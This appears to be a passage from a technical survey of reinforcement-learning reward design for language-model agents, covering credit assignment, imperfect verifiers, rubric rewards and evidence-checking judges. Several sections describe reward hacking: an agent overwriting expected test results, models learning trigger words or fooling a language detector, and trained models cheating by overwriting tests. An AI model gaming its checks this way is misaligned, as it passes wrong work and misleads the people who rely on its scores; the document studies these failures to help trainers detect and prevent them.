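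AdaStep's average success was higher than GiGPO's in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.5 to 9.4 points, and calculating the credit took only about 1% longer. Each average covers three training runs, and some of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, such as the 0.7 points for the smallest model on WebShop. The 4.8-point difference for the 7-billion-parameter model there is more convincing.

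### A convergence proof and its assumptions

SeeUPO updates an episode's turns from last to first, and it comes with a proof by backward induction that it reaches the best policy. Once the agent makes the best final move from every situation, what follows each second-to-last move depends only on chance, so the trainer can find the best second-to-last move. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, back to the first.

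The proof covers multi-turn contextual bandits, in which each turn is a separate choice given the situation so far. It also assumes that later turns stay as good as they were while earlier ones change, which isn't guaranteed when the turns share parameters. PPO has a similar guarantee, but only with a perfect critic. Neither proof is a strong reason to choose one method over the other for a real model.

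The experimental results are more persuasive. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with SeeUPO averaged 60.8% across AppWorld (tasks in simulated apps) and BFCL v4 (function calling). The reported relative gains over other methods were 43% to 55%, which implies that those methods averaged about 39% to 42%. The backward order also did better than other orders, as the theory predicts, so it may be useful even when the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

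### Weighting tokens within a turn

Turn-level credit still gives every token in a message the same number. An agent's message often consists of long reasoning followed by a short command. If a 1,000-token message ends in a 40-token command, 960 of the update's terms come from the reasoning and 40 from the command. A trainer could multiply the command's terms by 24 to give both parts equal weight.

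This may achieve less than it seems to, because the model's reasoning has often settled what the command will be before the model starts writing it. The command's tokens then have a probability near 1 and a gradient near zero, which stays small even when multiplied by 24. The decisive token may be in the reasoning, where the model chose one tool over another.

Another option is to update only the actions at which the policy was most uncertain, which is how Zhang describes CARL. In the tasks its developers tested, CARL matched the performance of training on all actions with 72% fewer gradient updates. The reduction applies to updates and not to episodes, which usually use more resources.

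Weighting tokens by uncertainty can also introduce a bias if the weight depends on the chosen token's own probability. A weight based only on the text before the token is the same for every token the model might choose, so the baseline argument still holds. Suppose the model writes "First" 95% of the time and "Let" 5% of the time, and the choice has no effect on success. If the agent's chance of success was 40% at the start and is now 70%, GRPO gives both words an average credit of +0.30. Without a mask, the updates from the two words cancel on average. A mask that drops tokens with a probability above 0.9 removes "First" from the update but keeps "Let", so training makes "Let" more common even though it is no better than "First". Accurate value differences avoid this problem because they give both words an average credit of zero.

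### Matching the method to the task

Whole-episode credit is a sensible starting point if groups regularly contain both successes and failures and it is practical to run many episodes. If learning is slow, the trainer can restore a few dozen states, try different actions from each, and measure how much the outcome changes. If it changes a lot at particular turns, finer credit is worthwhile. GiGPO and AdaStep suit environments where states recur, and a turn-level critic suits environments where the history predicts the outcome well. If the agent almost never succeeds, rewards for individual turns will probably help more than any new way of dividing the final reward.

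Researchers have not yet settled whether to spend a fixed budget on more episodes or on better credit assignment. Zhang knows of no systematic answer, but expects finer credit to become more worthwhile as episodes get longer.

### Testing a claimed improvement

Papers on credit assignment often leave out information that a reader needs to judge them. Zhang checked 42 of them in full:

| What the paper reported | Number of papers |
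|---|---|
| A comparison with a matched whole-episode method | 40 |
| A test that removes or changes the credit component | 39 |
| Fully equal model, data and budget | 19 |
| The extra cost as a measured number | 21 |
| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated its training runs, compared with 9 of the 27 on agents. The 42 papers aren't a random sample, so these shares may not apply to the whole field. If a paper doesn't report repeated runs, that also doesn't show that its method fails.

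Equal budgets are especially important when comparing methods that run extra branches. In the earlier example, eight branches from each of three turns added as many turns as 12 complete episodes, so a fair comparison would give the simpler method 12 extra episodes. Comparisons with methods that use a critic should also account for the critic's training time and memory.

Repeated training runs show whether a difference between methods is larger than chance would produce. If two methods each have three runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 1.6 points. A gain of less than about 3 points is weak evidence that one method is better. Evaluating one trained model several times doesn't replace repeated training runs, because another run could have produced a better or worse model.

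To check whether a gain comes from crediting the right turns, a trainer can shuffle the credit among the turns of each episode and leave everything else unchanged. If performance stays the same, the gain came from something else, such as larger updates. The random citations in the Self-Credit experiment were a test of this kind.

Another team reran these methods to compare them with its own, AdaStep, and GiGPO again beat GRPO with the two larger models. With the smallest model, HGPO, which matches histories as well as states, reached only 43.4% on WebShop, compared with GiGPO's 64.6%. The team had an interest in showing that AdaStep was better, but little reason to favor GiGPO over HGPO.

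Zhang also proposes a "claim card" that states exactly what a credit estimate means. For the choice between two tools, it might contain the following:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit and comparison | One tool call, compared with the agent's usual choice |
| State | A snapshot of the sandbox, with a list of what it leaves out |
| Source of the alternative result | A real rerun, a similar recorded case or a model's prediction |
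| Rest of the episode | Which policy finishes it, how long it may run, how chance events occur and what scores the result |
| Evidence and uncertainty | How often each tool was used, the number of repeats and an error range |
| Use in training | As a reward, an advantage, a mask or a weight |

The card would prevent the common mistake of treating a model's guess about an alternative action as a measured effect. No independent researchers have tested it yet, and filling it in doesn't make an estimate correct.

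The most direct test of a credit assignment method uses a task whose decisive step is known. For example, a task might have ten turns, of which only the fourth matters. At that turn the agent opens one of two files, each half the time, and it succeeds 90% of the time with the right file and 10% with the wrong one. The true advantages are +0.4 and −0.4 at the fourth turn and zero at every other turn, and the trainer can compare a method's estimates with these values. GRPO's credit for an irrelevant turn is off by about 0.5 in every episode, although the errors average to zero across episodes. The trainer can then add irrelevant turns until the task has 100, or make tools fail at random, and see how quickly each method's estimates get worse. Training agents on the same tasks with equal budgets would show whether more accurate credit also leads to faster learning.

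## When an automatic check marks the outcome wrongly

The methods described so far divide up a final reward without checking whether it is correct. An outcome is "verifiable" if a program can mark it right or wrong, but the program can mark it incorrectly. A program that compares answers as text will reject "0.5" if the answer key has "1/2". A test suite accepts any program that passes its tests, including one that fails on inputs the tests leave out. Even a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes a formal statement, which may not express the intended problem.

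*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors and traces them to four places: the answer key, the software that extracts the answer, the check itself, and any access that lets the model alter the check. Programs that match answers err mostly by rejecting correct ones. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average, and 42% to 65% on general science questions. Test suites more often err by accepting wrong work. In one audit, an automated attacker found incorrect patches that passed the tests for more than a quarter of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified.

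### Errors that depend only on correctness

Let α be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong attempts that the verifier accepts, and β the false-negative rate, the share of correct attempts that it rejects. If the agent truly succeeds with probability *r*, the expected observed reward is

$$r(1-\beta)+(1-r)\alpha=\alpha+(1-\alpha-\beta)\,r$$

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.15, the average observed reward is 0.05 + 0.8*r*. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has an average observed reward of 0.29, and each 10-percentage-point rise in its true success rate raises that average by 0.08.

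The same formula holds for a single attempt, with *r* equal to 1 or 0. The first term, α, is the same for every attempt, so it acts as a baseline and drops out of the average gradient, leaving the true gradient multiplied by 1 − α − β. In the example, the expected gradient keeps its direction and 80% of its length. The variance of the reward hardly changes, so a trainer needs about 1.6 times as many attempts (1/0.8²) for the same precision.

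*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the two conditions behind this result. The check's error rates must be the same for all prompts and answers, and the chance of an error may depend on whether the answer is right, but not on anything else the model wrote.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) write *J* for the multiplier 1 − α − β. When *J* is positive, the model learns. When it is zero, the verdicts carry no information, and when it is negative, training makes the model worse. In their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks, accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative, as the theory predicts.

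The 80% figure applies to the gradient before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With the division, Rad and colleagues show that the gap in average advantage between correct and wrong attempts is *J*/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. The table compares this gap with the one a perfect verifier would give, for large groups:

| True success rate on the prompt | Signal left without the division | Signal left with the division |
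|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 61% |
| 30% | 80% | 81% |
| 95% | 80% | 44% |

When the model almost always solves a prompt, most rejections are verifier errors, and they add spread to the rewards in a group that would otherwise have very little. The update for each prompt still points in the right direction on average, but the prompts' relative weights change, so the direction of the combined update for a batch can shift somewhat.

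A trainer who knows both error rates can replace each observed reward *o* with (*o* − α)/(1 − α − β). In the example, an accepted attempt then counts as 1.19 and a rejected one as −0.06, and the corrected reward equals the true reward on average. GRPO undoes this correction when it subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, so Cai and colleagues apply it after that step. If the errors depend only on whether the attempt is correct, though, the correction does little more than a higher learning rate would. Gupta and Joshi report a benefit of 1.2 to 2.8 points with real answer checkers.

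### Errors that the policy can learn to cause

The formula fails when the verifier's mistakes depend on something the policy can choose. Suppose a coding agent can solve a task honestly or overwrite the file that holds the expected test results. Honest attempts pass the check 28.5% of the time. The exploit passes 60% of the time and never solves the task. At the start, the agent uses the exploit in 5% of attempts, so the mean reward is

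$$0.95\times0.285+0.05\times0.60\approx0.30$$

If the verifier's error rates on honest attempts are the ones given above, the honest pass rate of 28.5% corresponds to a true success rate of 29.4%.

| | Observed pass rate | Observed advantage | True success rate | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work, 95% of attempts | 28.5% | −0.02 | 29.4% | +0.01 |
| Exploit, 5% of attempts | 60% | +0.30 | 0% | −0.28 |

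Both advantages have the wrong sign. More attempts will only make the trainer more certain of them.

The policy gradient favors the exploit, but this is hard to see from the overall error rates. Across all attempts, the verifier accepts 8.8% of the wrong ones and rejects 15% of the correct ones, so *J* is 0.76, only slightly worse than in the harmless case. If skill on honest attempts stays the same while the exploit spreads to half of all attempts, the observed success rate rises from 30% to 44% and the true rate falls from 28% to 15%. When the exploit reaches 95% of attempts, the observed rate is 58% and the true rate is about 1%.

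The agent may also get better at solving tasks honestly during training. If its honest attempts began passing the check more than 60% of the time, the exploit's advantage would turn negative and training would discourage it. An exploit is therefore most dangerous on tasks that the agent can rarely solve. Gupta and Joshi similarly found that models able to modify their verifier learn to do so most readily when honest reward is scarce.

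Finer credit assignment makes the problem worse because it reinforces the exploit faster. With whole-episode credit, the agent has to use the exploit about 11 times before the exploit's average credit is two standard errors above zero, which takes about 220 attempts. Every other turn in the episode also gets the same credit as the turn that overwrites the file. An accurate turn-level critic, trained on the same verdicts, would give that turn +0.30 each time and the other turns no credit. Continuation estimates and restored branches have the same effect because they also measure value by the verifier's verdict.

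### Experiments with random errors

Random mistakes in the check do little harm in some experiments. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three tests each. In the main experiment, they reversed all the test results for some groups of attempts. The average score late in training was 0.890 without reversals. It stayed within 1 point of this when they reversed up to 20% of groups, and within about 2 points at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

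Reversing every mark in a group changes the sign of each advantage but not its size. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is 1 − 2*p* times the correct one, so at 20% noise it is 60% of its correct size. Errors in marking individual attempts did more damage. At a rate of 10%, they lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, and errors in individual tests lowered it to 0.854. Each of these results comes from only two training runs. Like the random grader errors in the simulated back office, errors within a group create false differences between attempts.

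Other models tolerate less noise. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that level. Tolerance in one model family is therefore weak evidence of tolerance in another.

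### Experiments with systematic errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors that a model could learn to cause or avoid. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the exact answers, so they could track true accuracy throughout.

| The verifier's error | Effect on training |
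|---|---|
| Random mistakes at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Much slower learning, until the model finds a way around the rule |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Accuracy stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | Accuracy stops at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier |
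| Accepts anything that contains "python" | Accuracy falls to 0.6% |

False negatives mostly slowed training, since the model could still earn reward by solving the problem another way. When the verifier rejected answers in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. The OLMo model kept writing in English but inserted repeated words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language.

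The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different habits. A model that opened with "Certainly" could still do the arithmetic correctly, while one that wrote "python" tended to write code and then invent its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the trigger's conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the attempts that contain it. Common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value usually disappeared before the model could learn from them. The exploit in the coding example has a negative value and is not rare in this sense, since a habit that appears in 5% of attempts turns up in about a third of groups of eight.

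The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted how well training went. When Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer mistakes at the start than when it accepted them on both sides, but training went worse. The one-sided errors apparently led the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

Using a perfect verifier on every tenth training step was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct work.

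### Weak tests that were already in use

Planted errors show what can happen, but not how often ordinary test suites cause it. Chuyifei Zhang tested this on MBPP in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), comparing training runs that used the original tests as the reward, about three per task, with runs that used an extended suite of about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, including the 250 tasks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the five random seeds.

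The weaker tests raised the measured reward by 8.37 points but barely hurt true performance. On new tasks, the model trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained with the weaker tests. The upper end of the one-sided 95% interval was 0.75 points, within the study's preregistered margin of 1.5 points. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded attempts that the extended tests rejected and found that about 48% were actually wrong. Most of the other rejections were artifacts of the test suites.

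Training didn't increase the share of false positives over 400 steps, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. The result probably differs from the "python" experiment because these errors had little in common. Each weak test accepted a specific wrong program for one task, so rewarding that program taught the model nothing it could reuse on other tasks. A word or habit that works on every task is much easier to reinforce. The models were small and the training was short, so a stronger model might still find a general weakness in the tests.

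There is less evidence about agents. Gupta and Joshi's review found audits of the verifiers used for agentic tasks but no studies of how their errors affect training. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Agents can also do things that a model writing an answer can't, such as editing the tests. Khalifa and colleagues studied a simpler setting where models could overwrite the test program. They first trained six models on recorded solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. During the reinforcement learning that followed, two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps and their true performance collapsed.

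### Improvement from meaningless rewards

A test score can rise even when the verifier doesn't work. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have a *J* of zero, so the formula predicts no systematic improvement.

The effect depends heavily on the model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards did little for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and eventually made it worse. Researchers have offered several explanations:

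- **Memorized problems.** Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of them from memory, compared with 3.8% for Llama. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found only a slight gain on LiveMathBench, which showed no such signs of memorization. The same questions improved there whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, so the model may simply have learned the expected answer format.
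- **Clipping.** The clipped objective can strengthen what a model already tends to do, even when the reward is random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that such training mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.
- **Skills the model already had.** *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that random updates can make an existing ability easier to use if the prompt already brings it out. It trained a model on meaningless tokens with and without a mathematics instruction, and the results differed sharply.

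These explanations may all be partly right, and the disagreement is unresolved. In each case, a trainer can respond by adding a run with random rewards and testing the result on problems published after the model's training data was collected. If random rewards produce most of the gain, little of it is due to the verifier.

### Flawed tests in evaluation

Audits of coding benchmarks show that even carefully prepared tests can easily mark outcomes wrongly. The audited tests were for evaluation, not training rewards, but trainers use the same kind of tests for both.

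In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that models often failed. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. The rate is probably lower among the remaining problems, which models failed less often. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, were broken.

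The comparisons on SWE-bench Verified in earlier sections also rely on these tests. Flawed tests affect all the methods, so the differences between them are more trustworthy than the absolute scores, but a lead of a few problems is even weaker evidence than it seemed. In training, GRPO usually gets no learning signal from a task whose tests reject every correct solution, because all the attempts fail. If an occasional attempt passes by guessing an unstated detail, training will reinforce the guess.

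In June 2026, METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The estimate was 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, and METR doesn't consider the figures robust. In training, the same scoring choice would determine whether the model learns to cheat.

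### How to test a verifier

A trainer can find many of these errors before training starts by testing the verifier on cases whose correct verdict is known. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report by the Tencent Hy Frontier Team on an agent that operates desktop software, describes such a test. For every training task, the verifier must reject the starting state and accept a reference solution.

The invariant catches broken tasks with little work, but it can't show that the verifier measures the right thing, because the verifier and the reference solution may rely on the same wrong assumption. For example, a test that requires a particular function name will accept a reference solution that uses it. The team therefore adds two probes. One changes a successful result into a plausible but incorrect one, which the verifier should reject. The other reaches the goal in a different legitimate way, which the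 verifier should accept.

The table applies these checks, together with planted exploits, to a coding task:

| Case | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched code with the original bug | Reject | The agent can earn reward by doing nothing |
| Reference solution | Accept | The task is broken or impossible |
| A correct fix with a different design | Accept | The tests demand details that the task never mentioned |
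| A fix that fails on one type of input | Reject | The tests are too weak |
| Overwritten tests or copied expected results | Reject | The agent can exploit the verifier |
| A sandbox that crashed | Neither: record an infrastructure failure | Equipment faults will look like bad decisions |

The planted exploits should include everything the agent's permissions allow it to do. Running the final tests from a fresh copy that the agent can't reach is safer than relying on detecting changes. Gupta and Joshi report that stricter graders in one set of agent tasks cut exploits from 6.5% of attempts to 0.8% without lowering task success. Passing a few probes is weak evidence that a verifier is reliable. Even if it rejects all of 60 similar exploits, its true acceptance rate for such exploits could still be as high as 5%.

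Repairs also need testing. In one audit, tests that a language model wrote to fix weak suites were defective 62% of the time and rejected the reference solution. The Tencent team reruns the invariant and the probes after every change to a task.

Infrastructure failures need their own label because neither a pass nor a fail describes them. The Tencent team discards attempts corrupted by these failures and keeps ordinary failed attempts. Discarding is safe if the agent had no part in the failure. But an agent that can crash the sandbox can escape the penalty for an attempt that is going badly, much as it can by running into a time limit.

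The trainer should then check the verifier on the model's own work, for example by reviewing 100 accepted and 100 rejected attempts by hand. With α = 0.05, β = 0.15 and a true success rate of 30%, about 12 of the accepted attempts would be wrong and about 6 of the rejected ones correct. Even a low false-positive rate can give wrong work a noticeable share of the reward, because most attempts are wrong. For code, a program can do part of this review. Zhang ran 16 sample solutions per task from the untrained model through both test suites, and the results predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs.

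One review before training isn't enough, because the model changes and may find errors in the check that it rarely triggered at first. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both of the check's error rates on the model's outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a more trustworthy score alongside the training reward. The score can come from a larger test suite or from human review of a small sample, as long as the trainer never uses it as a reward. If the training reward keeps rising while the independent score stays flat or falls, the trainer should stop the run and read the attempts that earned the most reward.

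## Designing rewards when no check can settle the outcome

Many tasks have no test suite or answer key. A program can sometimes check part of the result, such as the figures in a financial report, but not the advice based on them. The quality of a speech or poem is entirely a matter of judgment. Other tasks have a definite outcome that arrives too late for training, such as whether a patient recovers or whether engineers can still maintain the code a year later.

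In each case the trainer needs a substitute score. If the real outcome will be known later, the trainer can save the episodes and then check how well the scores predicted it. This test should compare attempts at the same task, since a score that only distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones is useless for GRPO.

### Checking what a program can check

A program's errors are usually easier to find and fix than those of a judge (a language model that scores outputs), so it makes sense to use the judge only for what a program can't settle. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, do this one criterion at a time for questions about images. Each question's rubric has about three criteria. For 61% of the criteria, a language model only extracts a value from the answer, such as a time or a position, and a program compares it with the correct value. A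 judge scores the answer on the remaining criteria.

Their method, RLR³, hides the correct value from the extracting model, which might otherwise copy it. It also hides the image from both models, so that neither can solve the problem itself and fill in an answer that the policy never gave. The researchers tested these precautions on deliberately bad answers:

| Setup | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Undeserved credit, no final answer | Undeserved credit, adversarial answer |
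|---|---|---|---|
| RLR³ | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 18.7% |
| Correct values visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

The setups were almost equally accurate on ordinary answers. A trainer who tested only those would miss the differences in undeserved credit.

Training with RLR³ beat training with a reward for the final answer alone on all three datasets, by 0.8 to 1.7 points on the average of 15 benchmarks. Yu and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its scores on those benchmarks, so the absolute scores are probably a little high.

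*Qwen-AgentWorld* also combines rubric and rule-based rewards, but uses them to train its simulator rather than an agent. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which a mix of verifiable and rubric rewards worked better than either alone.

When a reward combines a rubric score with the result of a rule, the weights can be misleading because GRPO uses only the differences within a group. Suppose the rubric score has a weight of 0.9 and the rule, which gives 0 or 1, has a weight of 0.1. If the rubric scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.05 and half of the attempts pass the rule, the weighted standard deviations are 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for the rubric and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the rule, so the two have about equal influence. If every attempt passes, the rule has no influence because it adds the same amount to every reward.

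Task designers can also make more of a task checkable. In *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) give an agent a short document of invented conventions, such as an internal threshold, which determine a single right answer. One agent passed 68% of attempts with the document and none without it. They didn't train a model on these tasks, so it isn't known whether such training improves professional work more generally.

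### Writing a rubric and combining the verdicts

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. For each question, a stronger model wrote 7 to 20 criteria based on a reference answer and labeled them essential, important, optional or pitfalls to avoid. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored answers in one of two ways. In explicit aggregation, it decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria met:

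$$R=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the judge accepts criterion *j* and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is its weight. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation did better overall, although its scores are harder to inspect.

A further experiment used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and compared several sources of reward:

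| What the judge uses | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model's rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone gained about 8 of the 12 points that the best rubric did. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving the judge something specific to compare each response with.

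#### Weighted sums and all-criteria rules

With a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several minor ones. The opposite extreme is to give a reward of 1 only if the answer meets every criterion. This is strict, but it magnifies the judge's mistakes. If there are ten criteria and the judge is right about each of them 95% of the time, independently, a fully correct answer passes with probability

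$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

An answer that fails one criterion still passes with probability 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 3%. If these were the only two kinds of answer, the false-negative rate would be 40% and the false-positive rate 3%, so the average gradient would be 57% of the length it would have without grading errors.

In RLR³, for example, the scoring model judges 95.0% of individual criteria correctly, but it judges every criterion of an answer correctly only 87.3% of the time. If errors were independent, the figure would be 85% with about three criteria per answer.

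The all-criteria rule also gives the model few successes to learn from, a problem Tian and colleagues acknowledge. A model that meets each of ten criteria 70% of the time, independently, meets all ten in only 2.8% of attempts. Even with a perfect judge, about 80% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success and so provide no gradient.

RLR³ gives zero to an answer that clearly fails an essential criterion, and it counts the other criteria only once the answer meets the essential ones.

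*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes another compromise, ProRubric. It sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as the phases of a medical consultation, and an answer gets a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Let $W_k$ be group *k*'s share of the total weight and $p_i$ the probability that the model meets criterion *i*. If the criteria are independent, the benefit of improving one of them is

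$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=W_k\prod_{j\neq i}p_j$$

where the product covers the other criteria in the same group.

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, two of which are an emergency referral and a reminder to drink water. In a weighted sum, each adds 0.10 to the reward. If they are grouped instead, a response earns their combined 0.20 only by meeting both. When the model makes the right referral 20% of the time, adding the reminder then raises the reward by only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 on average. Once the model always includes the reminder, a correct referral adds 0.20.

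ProRubric also adds a failure clause to each group, which cancels the group's credit if the answer does something like delay urgent care. ProRubric tests what each reward encourages by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. A harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about 1 point.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
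| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

The weighted sum gives a large reward for mentioning things and only a small penalty when the main advice is missing. A trainer can run this test in an afternoon, before any training.

The trained models behaved as the test suggests. The researchers measured coverage with HealthBench's criteria for each case, which resemble the training rubrics. They measured appropriateness with physician-written criteria that they had kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly:

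| Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained with a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained with ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

ProRubric improved on the weighted sum by both measures. It also had a slightly higher average over seven benchmarks in medicine, science, writing and dialogue, at 46.9 compared with 45.6 for the weighted sum. The untrained model averaged 39.2. But ProRubric's medical answers were still much less appropriate than the untrained model's. Training the model to imitate example answers, without any reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness above the untrained level, so it is an obvious method to try first when good examples are available.

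### Showing the judge what the agent did

Judges tend to favor long, fluent and confident answers. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that a judge may therefore reward an agent for describing a task well even though it failed to complete it. An agent that writes "report updated" should get credit only if the file has changed and its figures are right.

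*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge called SAURON that looks for this evidence. An investigator searches the final state of the environment and the log of the agent's actions, and must give the location of the evidence for each claim. A separate check compares the claim with that source, and only confirmed claims can support a verdict. In one example, a saved report gave the user's Amazon spending as $1,147, but the account data in the log showed $1,832.48.

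They tested SAURON on 637 pairs of episodes, each with one clean version and one version with an injected failure. All the judges in the table used the same underlying model:

| Judge | Failures caught | Clean versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SAURON | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric, final response only | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric, with the full log | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf, environment only | 52% | 43% |
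| Gandalf, with the full log | 74% | 7% |

Access to the log helped the other judges a lot, but they still missed many cases in which the agent's claims contradicted the state of the environment.

SAURON's judgments differed from human labels on 65 of 2,586 criteria. All but three of these differences were over how to read the criterion rather than over the evidence. At this level of accuracy, a trainer may gain more from clearer criteria than from a better investigator.

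Cost is a more serious obstacle. Judging those 100 episodes cost $298, or about $3 each. At that rate, judging a training step with 64 tasks and eight attempts at each would cost about $1,500, and judging 100 steps would cost about $150,000. A cheaper model would reduce the cost, and the trainer could reserve the full investigation for a sample of episodes. Sanayei and colleagues leave training with SAURON to future work.

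*Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests the reward before an agent uses it. For each task, the system writes checks and tries them on correct results, results with planted errors and near misses. It accepts a repair to the checks only if every earlier correct verdict stays correct, then freezes the checks while the agent works. In one example, a report gives a completion rate of 92% although the source data give 78%, an error that a general judge could easily miss.

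The finished checks did not reverse the benchmark graders' ordering in 82.3% of pairs of results on one benchmark and 80.5% on another. When the system used the checks to revise and select an agent's work, the share of tasks that passed in all three runs rose from 45.0% to 54.0% on the first benchmark and from 78.4% to 83.7% on the second. But the researchers did not update the agent's parameters or evaluate the reinforcement learning branch of their method. Choosing among three candidates puts much less optimization pressure on a reward than hundreds of training steps do, so the results don't show that these checks are safe to train on. Language models also labeled the test cases, and the process can preserve their errors as firmly as their correct labels.

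### Preferences, reference answers and user feedback

Pairwise comparison suits tasks where comparing two answers is easier than scoring either one. A group of eight attempts has 28 pairs, and each attempt's reward can be the share of its comparisons that it wins. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) notes that the order of the answers can influence judges and that judges can favor their own outputs. Judging each pair in both orders cancels a constant preference for the first answer, but it requires 56 judgments instead of 28 and does not correct a judge's preference for its own outputs.

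Comparing answers also discards their absolute quality. The average share of wins in a group is always one half, so eight terrible answers produce as strong a signal as eight excellent ones. This is acceptable for style, but a task with a minimum standard needs a separate check. DPO also normally learns from a fixed set of pairs, which may not resemble what the model writes later in training.

A trainer with a reference answer can avoid using a judge. The model writes its reasoning, and the reward is the probability that it would then give the reference answer. If only one wording is correct, this probability is the chance of success after that reasoning, so the reward has the same average as a right-or-wrong reward but less noise. A long report, however, can be worded well in many ways, and the probability of any particular wording depends mostly on style.

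Frans, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, compared ways to teach a coding agent seven rules about how to present its work. LaTRO and VeriFree, two methods that use the likelihood of a reference, lowered the agent's success rate on the programming tasks to 14% and 20% respectively, compared with 33% for GRPO. An agent can follow such rules in many wordings, so the test was unfavorable to these two methods.

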